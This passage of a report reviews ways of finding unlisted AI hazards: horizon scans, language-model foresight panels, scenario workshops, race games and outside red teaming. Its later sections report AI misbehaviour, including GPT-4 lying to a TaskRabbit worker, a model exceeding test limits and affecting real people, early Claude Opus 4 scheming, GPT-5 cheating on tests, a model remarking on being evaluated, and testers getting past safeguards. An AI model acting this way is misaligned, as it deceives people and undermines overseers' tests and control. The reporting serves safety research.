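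In 2019, Sutherland and Ockendon put the exercise's total annual budget at £9,000 and said they often spent less. That is about £350 per participant, hardly enough to pay for months of part-time searching and a workshop, so the scan must depend on people whose time someone else pays for. For an AI scan, recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Sutherland and Ockendon had particular trouble finding people with a good grasp of a wide range of new technologies, and an AI scan would need many such people.

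### When software does the searching

Software can search far more material than 26 people can. Since 2006, the Australian government has used software called the International Biosecurity Intelligence System to watch for threats to animal, plant and marine health. It gathers news reports, research, blogs and social media posts that contain broad words such as "outbreak" or "dead", or the names of particular diseases. Registered users then promote the items that seem important and demote the junk. Analysts may produce up to five briefings a week from the results.

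In one case, the system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a farm in the UK. The farm had bought used equipment from a farm in France where the disease had struck. Further work showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. Australia responded by requiring all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival.

The virus was already known and people could search for it by name, but someone had to follow up the first report to discover the route by which it might travel. An AI developer could benefit from the same approach, because a familiar danger may reach people through a product or a group of users that nobody on the team had considered.

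Keyword searches work poorly for a hazard that has no name. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, which relied on 14 biodiversity professionals, says one advantage of using people is that they can identify issues with no established keywords yet. Broad search terms help when different hazards leave similar traces. For example, many diseases leave dead animals, so a search for "dead animals" can pick up signs of any of them. AI hazards may have no such shared trace. People who are becoming dependent on a chatbot might describe it online as a good friend, and a search for "harm" or "addiction" would miss those posts.

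Automated scans also miss anything that is not publicly available online, including most conversations between users and chatbots. Normally, only the user and the company that runs the chatbot can see those conversations.

### What scans of AI have looked for

Several organisations have scanned for AI risks, but much of their work tracks hazards that already had names. One example is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The researchers collected more than 183,000 transcripts of interactions with AI systems that people had shared on the social network X, and found 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

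Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion is unlikely to explain the whole rise, although wider use of AI agents could explain part of it. People tend to share their strangest conversations, so the figures do not measure how often scheming happens in ordinary use. The study's main contribution was finding behaviours in real use that researchers had previously reported only from experiments. This is important evidence about a known hazard, but the researchers had to know what scheming was before they could search for it.

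*Something Mysterious Is Happening*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, takes a similar approach to loss of control. The institute borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats and chose seven patterns of AI behaviour that might be warning signs, beginning with scheming. It reports that some of the seven have already appeared in experiments or in real use. All seven are signs of a danger that the EU Code of Practice already lists.

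*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) sorts passages about AI in companies' annual reports into preset risk categories. Under its rules, a passage that only vaguely connects AI to a risk area still receives that category, at the lowest signal strength, and "none" is only for passages with no AI-risk content. This makes faint mentions of known risks easier to find, but it may also hide an unfamiliar hazard, because the rules favour placing an unclear passage in an existing category.

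The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) covers six technologies: AI agents, AI companions, automated exam proctoring, personalised learning, coding assistants and confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. According to the project's web page, *TechSonar* draws on the "collective intelligence" of the EDPS's own staff. Because they know data protection well, the scan may be better at spotting privacy problems than other kinds of harm.

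To get from a technology to a named hazard, someone also has to say what could go wrong with it. For example, a developer looking at AI companions might consider emotional dependence, but the overreliance category that Saeri and colleagues gave their Delphi panel already included it.

An earlier OECD exercise drew on an expert group as well as published research. OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* lists ten priority risks, including more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and disinformation, concentration of power, and greater inequality. Each of these four has a close counterpart among the 24 risks in the MIT study, so they would add nothing to a list that already covered the MIT categories, though the OECD's choices may be good priorities for governments.

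The database behind those categories is a useful baseline for checking whether a scan has found something new. According to *The AI risk repository*, people recommended 78 further documents between March and December 2025, and nine met the criteria for inclusion. But a hazard enters the database only after someone has written it up in a suitable document, so a new one could be missing for months after users begin to notice it.

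### Language models as scanners

A language model can read more than any panel and score without fatigue, so researchers have asked whether it could also propose hazards. Two early tools did this for people designing AI products. AHA! (2023) used crowd workers and language models to fill in short scenarios with possible harms. Farsight (2024) suggested harms to developers as they wrote the prompts for an application.

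Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, argue that tools of this kind often focus on single applications and immediate harms. They wanted to find harms that spread through society, so they used a brainstorming method called the Futures Wheel. Participants put a new product at the centre and ask what would happen if people used it. They then ask what would follow from each answer, and by the third round they are considering effects on whole institutions.

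The researchers created a simulated panel of six AI agents, all running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Each agent had a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The agents worked separately on four products at different stages of development: a companion chatbot, a talking toy for children, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying.

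The team ran the panel 30 times for each product. After the team removed benefits and duplicates, an average of 27 to 47 risks per run remained, depending on the product. 42 experts and 42 members of the public did the same exercise individually, some with help from an AI model. Without that help, the experts produced 7 to 17 risks per product and the public 14 to 20. These counts are weak evidence of quality, however, because a model can easily produce more text.

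Other experts then rated the risks without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed them. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that each risk was new to them. The agents' risks averaged 2.99 for the griefbot, close to the middle of the scale, and 2.64 for the companion chatbot. Risks from human participants mostly scored between 1 and 2.3 for novelty and originality, but raters thought they were more likely and more severe than the agents' risks. Separate groups of experts rated the two sets, so some of the difference could come from the raters.

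Seven specialists, whom Fröhling and colleagues call domain leaders, also reviewed the agents' risks for the three less mature products. One said there were a few risks "that I never thought about in this way". The specialists rejected other risks as too vague, or as true of any AI system, such as a data breach, which could happen with almost any digital product.

The leaders then added 19 risks. One leader asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. Another thought the assisted-dying app could create a grey market in drugs. The agents had proposed broader risks for these products, such as a collapse of trust in educational institutions. A toy company could immediately test how its toy responds to a child who reports abuse, but it would struggle to test for a collapse of trust.

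### Does a model only repeat existing lists?

One objection to using a language model is that it learned from existing writing, so it will return existing hazards. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* accepts much of this objection. Its researchers asked five general-purpose models to list and rank the risks of AI in a branch of lung medicine. They treat the answers as hypotheses about what people currently say about AI safety, and recommend the method as a quick complement to a Delphi panel, "never a substitute".

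Several results from Fröhling and colleagues support the objection. For the companion chatbot, which was already in wide use, the agents mostly found risks that researchers had documented before. Repeating the panel also produced few new risks or benefits after about 20 runs. The agents had six different attitudes, but they all drew on the same model's knowledge.

Switching models did not fill every gap either. The researchers tried GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and all three produced almost no environmental consequences. Human reviewers noticed such a gap for the toy and added electronic waste to the list.

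Even a model that only repeats published work can find a gap in a developer's list of hazards. Fröhling and colleagues go further and conclude that their agents found risks nobody had categorised before, particularly for products that barely exist yet. The novelty ratings are weak support for this because they depend on what the raters had heard of, and nobody can yet check whether the risks for an imaginary product will materialise.

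While preparing for the 2026 conservation scan's workshop, the organisers discovered that two of the submitted issues had been written by generative AI. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. This is only weak evidence that AI does badly at the task, because if the organisers had picked 15 of the 88 issues at random, any two given issues would both have missed out about 69% of the time. The episode does show that organisers need to ask participants how they used AI. *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* proposes standards for disclosing this.

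A stronger test would use a model whose training data ended before a hazard became widely known. Researchers could ask it what harms a product is likely to cause, have reviewers who don't know what happened later score the answers, and count false alarms as well as hits. They would also need to repeat the test with newer models, because those available in late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.1 mini.

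It is safer to collect experts' own ideas before showing them a model's list, as with any ready-made list. However, some of the domain leaders liked having the agents' list because they didn't have to start with a blank page, and the pulmonology researchers suggest using their models' output as the starting point for an expert panel.

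## What do scenario workshops and simulation games reveal?

Scenario workshops and games are most useful for finding hazards that arise when people, organisations and AI systems react to one another. Delphi panels and horizon scans usually list issues separately, while workshop participants also ask who would respond to an event and whether the response would make things worse. This matters even for hazards already on the list. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19.

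### How a workshop gets to a hazard

Participants first choose drivers, which are uncertain factors that could strongly affect the outcome. They then combine different values of these drivers into situations, so two drivers with two values each give four situations, and three give eight. For each situation, they trace events forward, asking at every step what each actor would do, or they start from a disaster and work backward to what must have happened before it. They record each point where a safeguard fails or someone reacts badly as a possible hazard for the team to investigate.

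The choice of scenarios determines what participants can find. *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* (Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti, June 2026) bases its scenarios on two drivers, the attacker's skill and the sophistication of the attacker's AI tools. In the first scenario, an unskilled criminal rents an AI service that finds victims, writes personalised emails to trick them and sets the ransom. In the second, state-backed hackers combine AI with quantum computers to break encryption, and in the third, a criminal group releases an AI system that plans and launches attacks by itself. The second and third both combine a skilled attacker with sophisticated tools. No scenario has an attacker using simple tools, so two of the four possible combinations of skill and tools are missing.

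Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent such gaps by looking for a scenario for every combination of three two-way drivers, such as whether the harm is intended. This gives eight scenarios for each of four threats: concentration of power, loss of control, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They warn that an unplanned collection can be lopsided. Of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the agency's list of the capabilities it needed. A full grid spreads the scenarios more evenly within the four threats that the researchers chose at the start, but it would not reveal a fifth threat.

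### An example with rented flats

Suppose a housing association uses an AI model to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency and sends someone to the most urgent ones the same day. Before the launch, staff work through a list of possible problems, testing whether the model misjudges requests, treats some groups of tenants unfairly or leaks personal data, and it passes every test.

In a workshop, participants would start with the launch and keep asking what each person does next. They might imagine that tenants notice that requests mentioning water near electrical wiring get a quick visit. Some tenants ask chatbots to write their requests, and the chatbots start mentioning wiring whenever there is a leak. Repair crews waste days on dripping taps. To save the crews' time, a manager tells the model to treat a leak as urgent only if the tenant attaches a photo. Then an elderly tenant who doesn't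 know how to send photos reports water running into the fuse box, and the model puts the request in the ordinary queue, which has a three-week wait.

A rule meant to stop exaggeration can hide real emergencies. This hazard was not on the staff's list, and they could not have found it by testing the model before launch, because the manager had not yet made the rule. Participants would also notice that nobody checks the requests the model marks as routine. Staff could test for this hazard by submitting a few realistic emergencies without photos each time they change a rule. A tenant with no knowledge of AI could have thought of this story, and some organisers ask members of the public to write scenarios.

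### Playing a part, and assuming failure

When one person writes a scenario, all the actors in it may behave as that person expects. In a role-play game, different people play the company, the regulator and the attacker, and each has to respond to moves they did not choose. A facilitator decides the outcome of those moves and describes the new situation.

A pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, is quicker. The leader tells the team to imagine that its project has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts about a plan their colleagues like. A developer could run a pre-mortem before every launch at almost no cost, ideally with some outsiders taking part.

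### The 2017 Oxford workshop

In February 2017, 36 people attended a workshop in Oxford on how malicious people might use AI. Seven of them worked for OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft, and others were experts in fields such as cybersecurity, drones and law. The first day began with talks on neglected risks. After the talks, small groups discussed possible attacks and then defences. On the second day, some participants voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical.

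Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, combined notes from the workshop with their own research. They described 19 kinds of misuse (eight digital, five physical and six political) and illustrated some with short stories. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same brand that a government ministry uses. The robot follows the ministry's own robots into a lift, cleans corridors with them and explodes when it recognises the finance minister. The attack works because nobody at the ministry notices an extra robot.

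The report covered only deliberate attacks using technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues left out accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. They called the last two real and important, but beyond the report's scope. A developer who used the report as a general list of hazards would miss the hazards it left out.

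### The 2019 workshop on AI and crime

University College London held a two-day workshop in February 2019 with 14 academics, ten people from government, defence and the police, and seven from private companies. The university's announcement, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), reports that the study identified 20 ways in which AI could help criminals over the next 15 years. The organisers had collected examples beforehand from research, news and fiction. Participants worked in groups of four to six and could add other crimes, but the published results do not show which ones they added.

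The groups rated how much harm each crime would do, how much the criminal would gain, how easy the crime would be and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers combined the four ratings as follows:

severity = the smaller of (ease + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + gain)

Suppose a crime scores 2 for harm, 1 for gain, −2 for ease and 0 for difficulty of stopping. Harm and gain add up to 3, and ease and difficulty of stopping add up to −2. Its severity is the lower sum, −2, so it ranks below a crime that scores 0 on everything. This formula suits a police force preparing for crimes that are both likely and damaging. It suits a developer worried about rare catastrophes less well, because a crime that looks hard to commit will rank low however much harm it would do.

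### What had happened by late 2026

Brundage and colleagues warned that the scenarios in their report were not definitive forecasts. The University of Cambridge (2018) nevertheless said the report forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade, and an unprecedented rise in the use of bots to manipulate elections and news.

The report predicted digital deception well. It suggested that chatbots might impersonate a person in a video chat. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company, later named as the engineering firm Arup, had paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The report also expected AI to write personalised phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software. According to a 2024 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, cited by Helgeland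 and colleagues, attackers had used AI for phishing, developing malicious software and exploiting security flaws.

AI has also sped up the search for software flaws, as the report expected. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws, so the number they exploit has probably about doubled too.

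Attempts to use AI for political manipulation have had mixed results. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write social media comments. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials, but the Iranian operators' comments seem to have attracted little attention. The campaigns also relied on traditional methods, such as a front research centre with human staff.

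Real cases of the more dramatic physical attacks are harder to find. There is no well-known case of an assassin using a cleaning robot like the one in the story. Small drones have become common weapons, but human pilots fly the fibre-optic ones that worried conservationists in Ukraine. The report's physical scenarios often depended on an attacker getting a robot to work reliably in a busy place, while the digital ones needed only software that could be copied.

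UCL's ranking followed a similar pattern. The table shows the six crimes that caused participants the most concern.

| Crime | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | Yes, including in large frauds |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | No well-known case |
| Tailored phishing | Yes |
| Disrupting systems controlled by AI | No well-known case on the scale participants imagined, such as widespread power cuts |
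| Large-scale blackmail | Partly |
| AI-written fake news | Yes |

The blackmail entry only partly matches what has happened since, because participants mainly had individual victims in mind. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, extort them and help decide how much to demand. It is too early to call the two crimes without a well-known case false alarms, because the 15-year period runs into the mid-2030s.

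These results are less impressive than they look because many of the entries were broad, and researchers or criminals had already shown that some were possible. For example, researchers had built a system that wrote personalised phishing posts on Twitter before the 2018 report came out. Both groups were therefore better at judging which known techniques would spread than at discovering hazards no one had described.

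### What the two lists left out

Sexual images of real people are the clearest omission. Face-swapped pornography appeared on Reddit in late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were writing. They mentioned it mainly as an early sign that people might stop trusting video, and did not include it in their 19 kinds of misuse. It was not one of UCL's 20 crimes either, although it could fit under impersonation or blackmail. By October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found thousands of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on a single dark-web forum.

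UCL's participants tended to give lower ratings to crimes that severely harm one person at a time, which may help explain this. They rated the harm from AI-assisted stalking as low because it targets individuals, though they acknowledged that it can be extremely damaging. But such a crime can still become common if the tools are cheap and many people use them.

Neither list included help with making biological weapons, which is now in the first group of risks in the EU Code of Practice. The omission is surprising because terrorism was within the scope of both exercises, and one Oxford participant came from an organisation that works to reduce biological risks. No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, so the omission is not strictly a miss, but a developer who relied on either list would have had no prompt to test for this risk.

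### The OECD exercises

The OECD held a smaller discussion of future AI risks in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 11 outside participants included staff from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as academics and policy researchers. They discussed milestones in AI development and then what could go wrong. The summary lists cyber weapons, mass manipulation, job losses, unreliable AI in power plants and other infrastructure, loss of personal autonomy, and overreliance on AI. It also describes a feedback loop in which AI-generated text fills the internet and lowers the quality of the data used to train later models.

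Discussing consequences can reveal hazards like this last one, in which a single AI-generated translation may do little harm but large numbers of them can affect models that other companies build years later. The OECD group described the problem before Shumailov and colleagues showed in experiments in 2023 that repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can degrade them. But three developers had people in the room, so this is not evidence that outsiders saw something developers had missed.

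The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures began with a list before turning to scenarios. OECD staff compiled possible risks from research and earlier discussions, and the experts suggested changes. The resulting survey, in August 2023, had 131 items, including 43 risks, and experts rated each from 0 to 10 for importance and for how much governments could do about it. Some experts warned that people favour what they already know, and thought this had affected the first results.

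The staff then built their good and bad futures from items in the top fifth for importance and the top half for how much governments could do about them. This was reasonable for planning policy, but the second filter would exclude a grave hazard with no known remedy. The group later reported 38 risks and chose ten as priorities. By June 2024, it had more than 65 members, some of whom wanted more work on scenarios. One suggested exploring "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities improve dramatically while familiar problems, such as invented facts, remain. Such futures may be particularly useful to developers because they resemble the conditions in which people will use the next model.

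### Forty-three games about an AI race

In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of governments and technology companies competing to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Four games were for AI companies.

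In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others are doing. It can keep some of its choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results. If a team builds the most powerful kind of AI, a dice roll usually helps determine whether that AI is safe.

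The games repeatedly produced problems that depended on several actors. Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority in their own research. Teams signed agreements to slow down and continued in secret. When one side seemed about to win, the other sometimes used cyberattacks or military force to stop it. A developer that only tests its model for dangerous abilities would not find this last hazard, because a government that fears the model could attack even if the model works as intended.

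Some of these patterns came partly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and then reported that governments usually reacted too slowly. They had also written many of the possible harms from AI applications, which they called "concerns", before anyone played. The three main facilitators had helped to design the game and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they pushed stories in particular directions, both deliberately and unintentionally.

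The evidence also depends heavily on memory. Facilitators were supposed to complete a form after each game but did so for only 17 of the 43. For the paper, the three listed recurring patterns separately before grouping them. This may have reduced their influence on one another, but they had been exchanging lessons for years. A better test would give the same starting position to facilitators with different views and compare the hazards their players found.

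Organisers use other AI games to test emergency plans or develop forecasts. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to practise responding to an AI security incident, and used the lessons in a guide to sharing information. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Such exercises can expose missing safeguards, but participants usually start from a danger the organisers have already chosen.

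### A good story is not a likely one

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely, because more things have to happen. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole chain is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario was a special case of the first.

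Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to lengthen the list of things to investigate, and that estimating odds is a separate job. Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. The reply is sound as long as people keep the two jobs apart, but that is difficult in practice, as Cambridge's announcement of the 2018 report showed. A developer also still has to decide which scenarios to test in the limited time it has. One solution is to reduce each story to a short description of the moment a safeguard fails, then ask people who have not heard the story how likely that failure is.

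The objection about premises is harder to answer, because a longer list can still reflect the organisers' assumptions. Organisers can reduce the problem by letting participants choose some of the drivers, running separate groups with different facilitators and recording who suggested each idea.

The published accounts of the Oxford, UCL and OECD workshops do not compare their results with a developer's own list of hazards. The Oxford group could hardly have done so, because developers began publishing safety frameworks only in 2023. A developer could now make the comparison by having its safety team write and date a list before a workshop with outsiders, then testing its model for any hazard that came up only in the workshop.

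## What have outside specialists found when developers consulted them?

Outside specialists have mostly found new examples of dangers that developers were already tracking, flaws in particular safeguards, and weak points in developers' arguments that their models are safe. One finding, that an AI model unexpectedly began speaking in its user's voice, comes close to a new kind of hazard. Developers seldom publish what their own staff knew before consulting outsiders, so readers usually can't tell whether a finding surprised anyone at the company.

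### How a consultation works

A developer can ask specialists which dangers it should track, or ask them to probe a nearly finished model (red teaming). A fraud expert could answer the first question without seeing a model, before the company has designed any tests, and could name a danger the company wasn't tracking. Red teaming needs a working model, and the company usually tells the testers which subjects to concentrate on. They may still find something nobody expected, but perhaps only weeks before the planned launch.

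The 2024 paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how OpenAI organises red teaming. Staff first choose the areas to test, based on what they expect the model to do, problems with earlier models and likely uses. They then recruit outsiders who know those areas, decide which version of the model to give them, and supply instructions and a way to record results. Afterwards, staff decide whether each troubling example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. Because staff choose the areas before they recruit, the company's existing worries influence whom it invites.

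Outside testers get different levels of access. Some only chat with the model, as an ordinary user would. Others get a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them, or can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Some reviewers have more than 20 working days before release, some have less than a week, and some see nothing until the model is public. Outsiders generally have to keep the company's technical secrets, and the company decides whether to fix a problem, accept it or delay the launch.

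### What developers promise in their frameworks

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all mention outside experts in their current frameworks, but none of them sets out a regular process for asking outsiders which risks are missing.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined category for automated AI research and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google says it keeps looking for other areas, using its own lists of risks, its staff's expertise and "relevant external research", though published research may miss problems that chatbot users notice. It involves outside experts "as needed" when judging how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, and may consult others where appropriate. *Google DeepMind's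 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement but finds that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

OpenAI comes closest to describing outside advice on new risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, says that its process for identifying risks includes feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments "where appropriate". A later section says only that OpenAI "may solicit" such input. The company gives no timetable and does not say how it would record or answer a suggestion. It names only OpenAI employees as able to propose changes to the framework.

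OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its approach to the most serious risks. When OpenAI published the first version in 2023, it promised to keep searching for categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. Under the 2025 version, the company tracks a risk only if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable", according to its announcement of the update. These criteria keep the list manageable, but they would exclude a slow harm that people could still reverse, or one that nobody yet knows how to measure. An outsider could correctly identify such a hazard and still fail to get it onto the list. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising this framework.

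Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review, but they concern its conclusions about risk more than its choice of risks. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. It will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for feedback. A full external review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important safety information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on a page it updated on 2 December.

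The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they comment on its evidence, its reasoning and the material it withheld from the public. Their instructions do not specifically include looking for risks missing from the list, though they could raise an omission as a disagreement. They could also challenge the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that its analysis of the ways a misaligned model could cause harm is sufficient. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

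All three companies could therefore follow their frameworks without asking a panel of outsiders to name new hazards. The EU Code of Practice does not require this either, since it lists expert panels only as one suitable method.

### GPT-4 and the voice that nobody asked for

In August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4's release, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model. In the GPT-4 system card (2023), a report on the model's risks and testing, the company said it had consulted more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. It acknowledged that these experts tended to have ties to English-speaking, Western countries, which probably influenced the risks they noticed.

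The best-known result came from the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. In one exercise, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, after falsely claiming to have impaired vision. The team concluded that the versions it tested could not yet copy themselves and keep running without help, but it had no access to the final model and could not do further training. The lie was striking, but researchers had worried for years that AI systems might deceive people to achieve their goals, and the team was looking for such behaviour.

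Another outside expert connected GPT-4 to search and chemistry tools and showed that it could then find alternative chemicals for sale. Misuse of chemistry was already on OpenAI's list, but the demonstration drew attention to what the model could do with other software, which a team could miss by testing the model alone.

The finding closest to a new hazard came in 2024, when OpenAI gave GPT-4o to more than 100 outside testers. GPT-4o can hold a spoken conversation, and in rare cases it replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as their example of red teaming discovering a new risk. People already knew that software could clone a voice on request, but GPT-4o did it without being asked. In response, OpenAI limited the model to approved voices and added software to detect any departure from them.

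Neither the paper nor the GPT-4o system card records whether OpenAI's staff had thought of this problem before, or who heard the first example. OpenAI also reports in the system card that some people in early tests spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, but does not separate what outside testers noticed from what its own staff noticed.

### What government institutes found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with their developers. In much of their published work, they measure known dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, or look for ways around existing safeguards.

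OpenAI and Anthropic each described some of this testing in September 2025. CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. A skilled attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

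The institutes also found a way past Anthropic's safeguards that evaded its usual detection methods. In response, Anthropic redesigned part of its defences, because patching that one attack would have left it open to others of the same type. A single outside report can therefore have a large effect even when the danger is familiar.

UK AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the work was getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. This is useful information about a known hazard, and a developer could hardly compare rival companies' models in this way by itself.

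In one of the institute's own hacking tests, the Claude Mythos 5 model later went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that two of its outside testing partners had also seen models go beyond the boundaries of their tests. UK AISI and Anthropic then disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) lists the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. If the models behaved better because they were aware of being tested, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

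### What independent testers found

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. By Anthropic's account in the model's system card, Apollo did not discover the problem, because Anthropic's own staff had already seen similar behaviour in that version and others. Anthropic published no dated internal record to support this.

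OpenAI arranged for outside specialists to assess GPT-5 in areas including deception, laboratory planning and hacking. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which revealed many cases of the model cheating on tests. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and the answers made METR more confident in the results. Some outside findings therefore depend on what a developer is willing to tell the testers.

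In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors. Argon also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the result. When asked whether it was being tested, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" (the reasoning a model produces before answering). It also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests can no longer measure the limit of that ability.

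The table sorts the main findings by whether the hazard was new and whether the published record shows that staff had missed it.

| Finding | Found by | New kind of hazard? | Shown to have been missed by staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 lied to a worker to get help | Alignment Research Center | No | No |
| GPT-4 found chemicals to buy when connected to tools | Outside expert | No, a new route to a known hazard | No |
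| GPT-4o imitated users' voices | Outside testers, according to OpenAI's paper | Arguably | No |
| Attackers could take over ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | No | Probably, for these flaws |
| An attack got past Claude's safeguards | CAISI and UK AISI | No | Probably, for this weakness |
| Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a test | UK AISI | No | No, it happened in the institute's own test |
| An early Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived | Apollo Research | No | No, Anthropic says staff already knew |
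| GPT-5 cheated on tests | METR | No | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon often mentioned being tested | Apollo Research | No | No |

"Probably" is an inference in both cases. OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent quickly, and would probably have fixed them earlier if its staff had known about them. The staff did already know that attackers might try to hijack an agent, so the hazard itself was not new to them.

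A "no" in the last column often means only that the developer published nothing about what its staff knew. The lack of new kinds of hazard is more informative, though developers mostly asked these specialists about dangers they already had in mind. Someone who attacks a model for a few weeks also cannot easily find out what happens to a person who talks to it every day for a year.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

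Outsiders can also examine a developer's reasoning. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging human control was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one by other employees and one by METR. More developers could publish both internal and outside reviews, so that readers can see which objections only the outsiders raised.

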